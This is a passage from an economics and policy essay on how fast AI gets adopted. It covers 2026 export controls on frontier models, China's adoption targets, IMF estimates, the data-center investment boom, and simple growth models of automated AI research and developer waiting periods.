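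A queue delays adoption by a set number of years, no matter how valuable AI becomes in the meantime. If the whole economy had to wait four years for power and available technology grew by 30% a year, technology in use would be 35% of what was available. Cutting the wait to two years would raise the share to 59%. These figures exaggerate the effect, because firms can run AI in existing data centers, in other countries or on their own generators.

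### Government control of which models people can use

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut them off for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). By July 1, it had lifted the controls and Fable 5 was back worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

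Export-control law let the government act almost immediately. A June executive order had only asked developers to join a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not have made such a system compulsory without a law authorizing it. In Besley and Persson's terms, earlier governments had built the legal capacity to control exports, but nobody had built a system for licensing AI models. Officials therefore used an export-control order, which cut off far more people than it named.

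The government also pressured OpenAI, which initially released its GPT-5.6 models in June only to organizations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Receiving a model 19 days late hardly affects growth. Even if available technology grew by 30% a year, customers would be only about 1% behind, much less than if a developer voluntarily held back a model for a year. Uncertainty could do more damage. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear what had persuaded officials to lift the controls. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) states that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out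 that by October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A firm that cannot be sure of having its model next month has reason to pay for a second supplier or to keep staff who could take over, and both add to c.

The European Union published its rules in the 2024 AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Published rules make planning easier, but complying with them costs money. To use its powers well, the Commission will need people who can test the most advanced models, and AI developers can usually offer those people higher salaries.

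### China's targets and the case for spreading technology

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its AI Plus plan, which sets national targets for AI adoption. The plan calls for a "penetration rate" of AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, with AI throughout the economy and society by 2035. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

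If the rate in China's plan counted people or firms, rising from 70% to 90% in three years would correspond to an adoption rate λ of 0.37. The German survey implies 0.27, the highest of the European surveys. But the plan does not define what its percentages measure, so China might meet the target by selling phones with AI assistants that their owners never open.

Early figures do not show that the plan sped up adoption. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 249 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million at the end of 2025. These counts imply a λ of about 0.5 in the six months before June and about 0.2 in the six months after, most of which followed the plan's publication. Four months is too short a time to test the plan, and the number of personal users is a poor measure of adoption in factories and hospitals,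 where the plan is supposed to have much of its effect.

China's record with industrial robots is more encouraging for a directed strategy. After years of government support for automation, Chinese factories installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Rising wages and a huge manufacturing sector also contributed. But Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. Local officials who must report success to their superiors may also count software as adopted when it has only been installed.

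Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a general-purpose technology matters more than inventing it. Such technologies raise productivity only after many industries have adapted them, which takes decades. The country that gains most therefore needs enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology and close links between its universities and firms. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine-based manufacturing across its industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms made wider use of computers. Ding has also argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them.

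The adoption equation supports the argument when the follower is not too far behind. Suppose one country has the best AI and a λ of 0.2, and another gets the same AI a year later but has a λ of 0.5. If available technology grows by 30% a year, the first country's technology in use settles at 40% of the frontier and the second's at 48%. The second country loses this advantage only if it gets the technology more than about 1.7 years late.

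An important objection is that a country can spread only the technology it can get. The order against Anthropic showed that a government can cut off foreign users overnight. Open-weight models have stayed well within the 1.7 years, but a government could restrict those too. If AI can do much of the adapting itself, it may also need fewer engineers to spread than electricity did. Ding's theory is also based on only a few industrial revolutions, in which the winning countries had many other advantages.

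### What the IMF's numbers measure

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024) introduced the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which averages a country's scores, each from 0 to 1, in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labor market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. In 2023 Singapore scored 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.64 and India 0.49. Singapore also uses Claude far more per working-age person than India does, as expected if preparedness matters. But Singapore is much richer, which could explain both its score and its use of AI.

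*Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, by the IMF economists Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), gives a reason to doubt that the index predicts adoption. Across European countries and industries, the main driver of past AI adoption was wages, rather than digitalization or human capital, which are close to two of the index's four parts. This fits the automation condition, in which a higher w makes AI more attractive. Wages may also reflect some of the effect of capable government, since the two tend to go together. Either way, economists who use the index to set λ, as some have, are relying on a link between the index and adoption that still needs testing.

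The index's regulation score is meant to measure whether a country's laws and institutions can cope with AI, but a government could use the same institutions to spread AI or to ban it. In the equation for c, the index may approximate k, but it gives no value for h.

Misch and colleagues also estimated how much regulation could reduce Europe's gains from AI. They used a method that Daron Acemoglu had applied to the United States. It multiplies the share of tasks AI can do (about 20%, weighted by wages), the share of those for which using it is worthwhile (23%), and the resulting cost saving (about 15%). This gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7%. For 31 European countries, Misch and colleagues lowered the 23% to an average of 18%, because European wages are lower, but used a more optimistic estimate of what AI can do. Their preferred result is a gain of about 1.1% over five years. They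 calculated 44 scenarios, and the results for Norway range from nearly zero to 5.1%.

They then assumed that regulation halves the share of tasks AI can do wherever the rules apply.

| Type of regulation | Reduction in Europe's productivity gain |
|---|---|
| Data privacy laws | 10% |
| EU AI Act | About 15% |
| National rules for licensed occupations | About 15% |
| All three together | Well over 30% |

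Misch and colleagues chose the halving as an illustration, a midpoint between no effect and a complete ban. Since the gain is proportional to the share of tasks AI can do, the last row means that more than 60% of the potential gain comes from work covered by at least one of these rules. How much of that gain Europe would lose is unknown. If regulation reduced AI use in that work by only a tenth, Europe would lose about 7% of the total potential gain.

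By halving the gains from AI, regulation lowers Europe's growth by only about 0.07 percentage points a year, because the method predicts small gains to begin with. It holds AI's abilities fixed and leaves out new industries and faster research. If AI became cheap enough to be worthwhile for 80% of the tasks it can do, the gain would be about 3.5 times as large, and so would the loss from regulation. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of regulation, such as fewer accidents and more public trust, which could speed up adoption later.

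In *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025), a summary for the IMF's blog, Misch and colleagues recommend deepening Europe's single market and adjusting regulation dynamically. Their estimate has to assume how much of each regulated task still needs a licensed person, but officials could record that share in pilots like Utah's. For prescription renewals in Utah, it is 100% in the first phase, and the later phases will show how far it can safely fall.

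## How expectations and social choices steer which technology gets built

Licensing rules, wages and office routines affect how soon a firm uses AI that already exists. Developers and their backers decide earlier what to build, and in the adoption equation those decisions determine F, the available technology. Most AI growth models treat F as a single number that rises faster or slower. The sociology of technology would add two ideas. The first is that technology can develop in more than one direction. The second is that how fast it improves depends partly on how fast people expect it to improve.

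### What a bicycle is for

The standard bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel, and the rider sat above it. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, the athletic young men who rode this bicycle saw it as a "Macho machine" for impressing women, while women saw it as an "Unsafe machine" that caught their skirts and threw them off.

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) built a method on such differences. A researcher lists every group for whom an object means something, including people who oppose it, such as the Victorians who threw stones at cyclists. The researcher then works out what problems each group has with the object and what could solve them. Solutions can be social as well as technical. Women could start cycling because someone built a lower bicycle, or because people came to accept women in trousers.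 Finally, the researcher traces how the arguments over the object ended, which Pinch and Bijker call closure.

Closure can come about when a technology succeeds by solving a different problem from the one it was meant to solve. Dunlop and other supporters of the air-filled tire offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration, most engineers thought the tire was a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. Then riders who used it began winning races, and soon every serious racer had adopted it to go faster.

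Pinch and Bijker point out that performance on a racetrack may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary roads. Benchmarks could mislead AI developers in the same way. If developers compete on exam questions, offices may end up with AI that is better at doctoral-level science than at processing invoices.

The method largely leaves out power. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that it treats groups as equals and cannot explain why one group's design wins. It can also miss people who never had a say. For example, the clerks whose work an AI agent would take over probably have little influence on its design.

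### Machine tools and control of the shop floor

Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, treats power as central to the choice of technology. After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric built a record-playback system, which recorded a skilled machinist's movements and then repeated them. With the alternative, numerical control, programmers described a part mathematically and turned the description into cutting instructions, without needing a machinist's movements.

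The US Air Force backed numerical control, which MIT engineers developed. According to Noble, the military spent $62 million on development alone, and the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. He argues that managers favored numerical control partly because it moved control of the work from machinists to the office.

In the automation condition, a manager who wants control acts as if human work cost more than w. If v is what the manager would pay for control, the firm automates when

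μp + c < w + v

If human work costs $80, AI costs $85 including reorganization, and v is $10, the firm automates even though its costs rise by $5. Competitors should drive out firms that do this, unless somebody else pays, as the Air Force did. The effect is therefore most likely in military work and in industries with few competitors.

Numerical control also had a technical advantage that weakens Noble's case. Record-playback could only repeat what a machinist could already do, but the Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand. Kuttner and Fallows raise doubts about the effect on workers in an exchange of letters about Noble's later book. Kuttner, who ran a toolmaking company, writes that aerospace plants separated programming from cutting but had fewer than 10% of the installed machines. In small workshops, Kuttner saw the opposite of deskilling. Fallows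 praises Noble's history but thinks it overstates how far automation must oppress workers. Numerical control, like the CT scanners in two Massachusetts hospitals, allowed more than one division of labor.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

People also decide what to build by forecasting what others will build. Sociologists call such expectations "performative", meaning that people who picture a certain future take actions, such as investing, that help bring it about (Nerlich, 2017). Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises turn into requirements. An engineer who says that chips could be twice as powerful in two years may get money to try. Once managers and customers have planned around the promise, the engineer has to keep it.

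Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps of what its suppliers had to achieve, and by when, to stay on this schedule. A company that made lenses for chip factories could invest in the next generation because it knew makers of lasers and chemicals were aiming for the same date.

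A shared target still has to be physically possible. Intel expected the design behind its Pentium 4 processors to reach 10 gigahertz eventually, but overheating kept them below 4.

A shared forecast matters most when an investment pays only if others invest too. The value of a data center, for example, may depend on whether other companies build the power plants, chips and software it needs.

| Value if others build | Value if others do not | What the investor does |
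|---|---|---|
| $130 million | $110 million | Builds, whatever the forecast |
| $120 million | $70 million | Builds only if it expects others to |
| $90 million | $60 million | Does not build, whatever the forecast |

In the second row, optimism and pessimism are each self-fulfilling. A central planner would choose the better outcome, but a market could get stuck in the worse one.

With AI, the process can repeat itself:

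1. Investors and developers forecast that AI will soon do much more work.
2. They invest in chips, data centers and research.
3. The investment produces more capable AI.
4. They compare the results with their forecast, revise it, and invest more or less in the next round.

Frightening forecasts may also attract investment. An investor who hears that AI will take everyone's job may conclude that the market for AI is as large as the world's wage bill. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asks why pessimistic stories about AI have been so successful, and treats promises as part of innovation.

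The loop can reverse even while sales are growing, if they grow more slowly than expected. For example, a cloud company with annual sales of $100 billion might need $2 of equipment for every $1 of annual sales and replace a fifth of its equipment each year. If it expects sales to grow by 37%, it spends $40 billion on replacements and $74 billion on growth, or $114 billion in total. If it lowers its forecast to 10%, the total falls to $60 billion.

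In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid fiber-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the data, found that it was only doubling about once a year. Many of the companies went bankrupt, but their cables remained and made later internet services cheaper. A collapse in AI investment would probably leave less behind, because chips lose their value within years, though buildings and power connections last longer. *A Sociology of Expectations* adds that failed promises have sometimes severely damaged the credibility of professions and industries, which could make later promises harder to fund.

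The same forecast can speed up the building of AI and slow down its use. Suppose a firm could save $400,000 a year by spending $1 million on reorganizing around today's AI. If it expects next year's AI to need only $300,000 of reorganization, waiting a year loses it $400,000 in savings but cuts the cost of reorganizing by $700,000.

### How GATE treats investors' beliefs

*GATE* has an optional module in which the planner does not know how much AI will eventually be able to do. The planner considers several curves that relate computing power to the share of tasks AI can perform. The curves are identical at first, but all except one level off before AI can do everything. The planner discards a curve once AI passes the point where that curve levels off.

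Suppose the planner sees a 50% chance that AI will stop at 30% of tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 60%, and a 20% chance of full automation. Once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, the planner discards the first possibility, and the chance of full automation rises to 40%. Once AI passes 60%, full automation is certain.

In this module, the true curve always reaches full automation, so the planner never finds that full automation is impossible. GATE assumes this because it mainly studies the transition to AI that can do every task. Uncertainty can delay investment while the planner waits for evidence, but it cannot produce a boom followed by a collapse.

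The module captures part of the loop, since a planner who invests less learns more slowly what AI can do. It leaves out rival investors who copy each other and lenders who might lose confidence together. The planner learns only about AI's abilities, whereas a company building a data center needs to know whether customers will pay.

Growth models can influence investors. Epoch AI warns that the predictions of its GATE model depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. But an investor who sees only a chart of explosive growth may miss the warning.

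### The data center boom of 2026

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) summarizes. Of this, $1.3 trillion was for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a similar estimate by Morgan Stanley for seven companies, including Nvidia. That estimate excludes about $770 billion in debts and leases already on their balance sheets.

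These totals are a poor guide to how much the companies will soon spend. Almost half of Meta's $800 billion is for data center leases that have not yet begun, with payments lasting up to 30 years. If Meta paid $400 billion evenly over 30 years, that would be about $13 billion a year. Some of the money is for other things, such as Meta's consumer devices. Yearly capital spending is a better measure of the pace. Fortune (2026) reported in April that capital spending at the four biggest cloud and data center companies was just over $200 billion in 2024 and on course for nearly $700 billion in 2026.

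Existing demand explains part of this growth. IT之家's *数据中心四巨头未来数年将投入2.4万亿美元，豪赌AI基础设施* (2026) reports that revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rose 37% in the second quarter. Amazon said even $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 would not give it enough capacity to meet demand. But The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* finds that capital spending is growing faster than revenue at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

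Some of the demand also rests on expectations. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* puts the major cloud companies' unfilled orders at about $2 trillion, with more than $1 trillion of that from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both developers will need to keep growing or raising money to pay for their orders. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in one or both of them, so some of the money they invested may return to the cloud companies as revenue. Treating the orders as independent evidence of demand would therefore count part of the same optimism twice.

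Measured capability gives investors a reason for optimism, but they cannot predict revenue from it. If the price of AI work of a given quality falls 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI's benchmark data suggest, customers must buy 13 times as much of it to keep revenue level. They may, because cheaper and better AI is worth using for more tasks, but the surveys of firms show mostly light use so far.

Expectations probably explain much of the rest, especially the long leases and companies' willingness to spend more cash than they bring in. Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, has turned negative, and Oracle does not expect its own to be positive again until 2028. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the build-out would require $2 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030. That is about 12 times the current revenue of AWS,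 which brings in more than $40 billion a quarter.

Rivalry makes the boom harder to stop. In February, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that the companies were in "a game of leapfrog", while another said shareholders wanted returns instead of more investment. A company that doubts the forecast may keep building for fear of falling behind, and long contracts would oblige it to keep paying even if it changed its mind. Rivalry and long contracts can both prolong a boom, but they also increase the losses if the forecast is wrong.

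### Whether AI replaces workers or assists them

Economists have their own account of how people steer innovation, called directed technical change. In Daron Acemoglu's 2002 model, inventors choose which kind of worker or other input to make tools for. They can earn more from a tool if it helps produce expensive goods and if there are many people to use it.

In an economy with weak links, the first incentive could speed up growth. As AI makes most tasks cheap, the tasks that still need people become relatively expensive, so developers have more reason to automate them. This supports Coey's objection that Jones and Tonetti's model wrongly spreads research evenly across all machines. In GATE, economic incentives can change when AI takes over tasks but not the order.

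Acemoglu argues that incentives in the United States favor too much automation. With Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, he estimated that the US tax system taxes labor at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose a task costs $80 before tax when a person does it and $90 when AI does it. Taxes of 25% and 5% raise these costs to $100 and $94.50, so a firm chooses AI even though it uses $10 more of the economy's resources. Developers then have more reason to build AI that replaces workers.

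In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame the AI industry's goals. They think researchers have concentrated on matching human abilities and neglected tools that would give people new things to do, such as software that helps teachers adapt lessons to each student. In Pinch and Bijker's terms, one group's idea of what AI is for has prevailed too early.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply in *The Turing Transformation* that a tool can replace one person's skill and help someone else. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorizing the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which let many people without it drive for a living. A tax on automation could therefore block tools that help less-skilled workers. The reply weakens the case for judging AI by what its developers set out to imitate, but it does not address the objection to the tax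 system, which can still make AI look cheaper than it is.

A modeler could include this choice by dividing research between tools that automate tasks and tools that make people better at them. Which kind of research raises growth more depends on whether some essential tasks will always need people. If some will, tools that doubled the rate at which people improve would double long-run growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, though only from 0.5% to 1% a year. If machines can eventually do every task, automation research brings explosive growth closer, and shifting research to tools that assist people could delay it.

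## Whether AI that automates AI research escapes slow adoption

An AI company that builds a better programming agent can give it to its own engineers the same day, without buying a license, paying a mark-up or getting a works council's consent. If the agent speeds up work on the next model, AI could improve faster and faster inside a few companies while hospitals and ports change little. This possibility is the most serious objection to the idea that unions, regulators and cautious managers will slow AI down, because few of them can delay a developer's use of its own tools.

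In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that society may be slow to use AI in medicine and law. But he thinks that automating AI research is "enough", because millions of automated researchers could then solve whatever still prevents AI from automating everything else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote him in their slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*

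### The feedback equation

In the adoption equation, technology in use, D, closes a share λ of its gap with available technology, F, each year, and F grows at a rate that the modeler chooses. To include automated research, the modeler has to explain where the growth in F comes from. If AI improves itself, a better F produces more research, and

dF/dt = a × F

where a is the strength of the feedback. λ does not appear in this equation. F grows at the rate a however slowly everyone else adopts AI.

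But research also costs money, and customers pay only for AI that they use. If research depends on that income,

dF/dt = a × D

and slow adoption holds back the frontier itself. Suppose F and D end up growing at the same rate, s. Then s × F = a × D, so D/F = s/a. The adoption equation also requires that s × D = λ × (F − D). Combining the two gives

s² + λs − λa = 0

The table shows long-run growth when a is 0.3. The last column uses the S-curve version of the adoption equation.

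| Adoption rate λ | AI improves itself | Research needs income from use | Research needs income, S-curve adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 16% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 21% | 19% |
| Instant | 30% | 30% | 30% |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has estimated the value of a, and a real developer relies partly on its own AI and partly on other people's money. If each accounted for half of the feedback (dF/dt = 0.15F + 0.15D), growth would be 18% with λ at 0.05 and 22% with λ at 0.2.

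Better research tools also raise growth less when research needs income. Doubling a to 0.6 doubles growth from 30% to 60% if AI improves itself. If research needs income and λ is 0.05, growth rises only from 10% to 15%, because customers adopt the extra technology slowly.

Even if F escapes slow adoption, output might not. In the S-curve version with a low λ, D would fall further and further behind F, and the developers' progress would have little effect on the rest of the economy.

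### When the loops are strong enough

If a is fixed, F grows at a steady rate. Growth keeps accelerating only if each round of improvement leads to a larger one, even as new ideas become harder to find. Davidson and colleagues (2026) identify two feedback loops that counter this difficulty: a technological one, in which progress in one field of research helps the others, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

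For example, suppose that making software 1% better leads, through automated research, to a further 0.8% improvement, which leads to another 0.64%, and so on. The rounds shrink, and software ends up 5% better in total. Now suppose the original 1% also raises economic output, which funds enough extra research to add another 0.3%. Each round is then 1.1 times as large as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating.

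In this example, the explosion depends on the extra 0.3%, which arrives only after firms put the better software to use. If automated research alone produced 1.1% from each 1%, AI progress would accelerate even if adoption elsewhere were slow. The economic loop may not need to be large, since automating 5% of work outside software research is enough in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. But in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plainer account of their work, they write that the wider economy gets a boost only if AI is deployed throughout it.

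Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, has estimated the odds that each of three loops in AI development would keep progress accelerating. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgments, but they imply that the loop least exposed to the outside world is also the least likely to sustain itself. Better software needs only a developer's existing computers, while more chips need factories, power plants and permits.

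There are still no estimates of when acceleration sustains itself once the model includes economic feedback, a task that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as unfinished. A political economist would probably start with how developers decide whether to automate their research, which the paper also leaves for later.

### How much AI research AI already does

AI developers adopt their own tools quickly, but not instantly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The share of work that Claude did not lead therefore shrank at a rate equivalent to a λ of about 0.6. That is three times the Danish figure for firms'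 first use of AI, even though leading a task is a much deeper kind of use. Some of the increase reflects better models rather than faster adoption, and Anthropic's estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's staff also changed which tasks they delegated, so better judgment about what to hand over could explain part of the improvement.

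Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). For now, people do the parts of research that agents do poorly. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

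eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* covers OpenAI's earlier figures, from September. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the supply of computing power had grown too, so OpenAI could not tell how much the agents had contributed.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looked at the pace of progress instead. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it had unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating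 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Outsiders cannot check METR's explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the estimate is right, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each had contributed half in the past, doubling the rate of progress through algorithms alone would require algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

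Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so speeding up the work alone raises the pace of progress only by the square root of the speedup. To double or triple the pace, the work would have to go four to nine times as fast. She raises this estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

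Cotra fears that automating AI research could become self-reinforcing. By her simplest extrapolation, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive within a year. In the same calculation, a tenfold gain in researchers' speed has only doubled progress, which shows how much computing power also matters. If experiments and researchers' work both limit progress, speeding up the work alone will eventually stop helping.

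### What happens when a developer waits

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay.

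A delay in using a finished model for research matters more. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before each new frontier model may work on its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
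| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration. They are also forecasts of F, since employers must still be willing to use AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

A waiting period gives developers their own adoption lag. If F grows by a times its level L years earlier, its long-run growth rate solves s = a × e^(−sL). A 75-day wait lowers growth from 30% to 28% a year when a is 0.3, and from 100% to 84% when a is 1. The same delay lowers growth more when the feedback is stronger, much as slow adoption in the wider economy has a larger effect when the frontier moves quickly.

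### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, dispute the importance of this feedback. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They present the idea that AI is normal as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They reject the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

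*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Narayanan's slides of the same title, the invention is the large language model and the innovation is a code editor built on it. Diffusion begins when individuals use such editors to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt to what the technology allows, perhaps with software tailored to each person. A technology changes the economy during diffusion. Automating AI research speeds up invention, but a large gap remains between a model that does well in tests and a product people find useful.

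Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many limits lie outside the AI system, so they would remain even if AI improved itself. An AI system might design a drug in an hour, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered. A hospital would still need staff who trusted the system and a law that allowed them to use it. In the equations, F might follow its own path, but λ would change little.

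Limited use can also slow invention. Driverless cars improved slowly partly because developers needed experience on real roads, and safety concerns limited how fast they could get it. Wherever AI has to learn from use, part of the growth in F depends on D.

A published reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is a normal technology, because later effects may not be gradual. Jones and Tonetti's model supports this point, since growth in it can look ordinary for 75 years before becoming explosive. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't only extrapolate from the past. They also name the steps that take time, so a critic has to explain which of those steps AI would shorten.

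The two sides disagree less about the economy than their titles suggest. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. It gives more weight to whether AI will change what it means to be human, which a growth model cannot settle.

Aschenbrenner argues that automated engineers would remove the remaining bottlenecks themselves, which is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. Their reasoning suggests that some of these bottlenecks are not engineering problems. For example, a robot needs permission to practice medicine, and programming can't provide it. But AI could shorten the engineering steps, such as making products reliable or connecting them to a firm's old records, and new firms built around AI could avoid much of the reorganization that existing firms need. Aschenbrenner's argument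 is therefore strongest where the law allows a product, customers would accept it, and only the technical work remains.

Some people who work with AI accept that it improves itself but expect the effect to be limited. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) predicts a year or more of rapid progress, led by two or three companies, without a fast take-off. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading developers. The staff see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

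### What developers still need from outside

The disagreement is about how much a developer can supply for itself, and money is the clearest limit. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown roughly fourfold a year since 2023, to nearly $10 billion a quarter. At that pace, it would reach about $640 billion a year in 2028 and $2.6 trillion in 2029. Investors who expect large profits later can cover such costs for a time, which lets developers spend more on research than they earn. But investors are unlikely to do so for long at that scale unless customers across the economy are paying. Slow adoption could therefore have little effect on frontier AI for two or three years and a large effect afterwards.

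A strong enough software loop would remove this constraint, because better algorithms would let a developer make progress on a fixed budget. But the automated researchers still use computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, according to The Rundown AI, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Running the models costs OpenAI less than that, but every chip they use is unavailable to customers.

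A developer short of chips or power must therefore choose between giving more of its computing capacity to research, which lowers sales, and serving customers, which slows research. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. That would speed up F at first but reduce the income that pays for the next round, and other firms would have to reorganize around weaker models.

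AI can learn programming and AI research without data from customers, because developers' own offices produce plenty of records of that work. Those offices produce few records of how nurses hand over patients or how a port handles a damaged container. Automated researchers might get around the shortage with simulations or with methods that need fewer examples. If they cannot, AI will improve quickly at software and slowly at the work of occupations that adopt it last.

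Developers also need political permission, and a government can supervise a handful of companies more easily than millions of users. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their sale. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

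## How far these factors move the forecasts

Many economists already allow for slow adoption, at least informally, when they forecast AI's effects, while most growth models leave it out. Adding the obstacles described in earlier sections could therefore change a model's forecast a great deal, but lowering an economist's forecast to account for them might count them twice.

### What forecasters already assume

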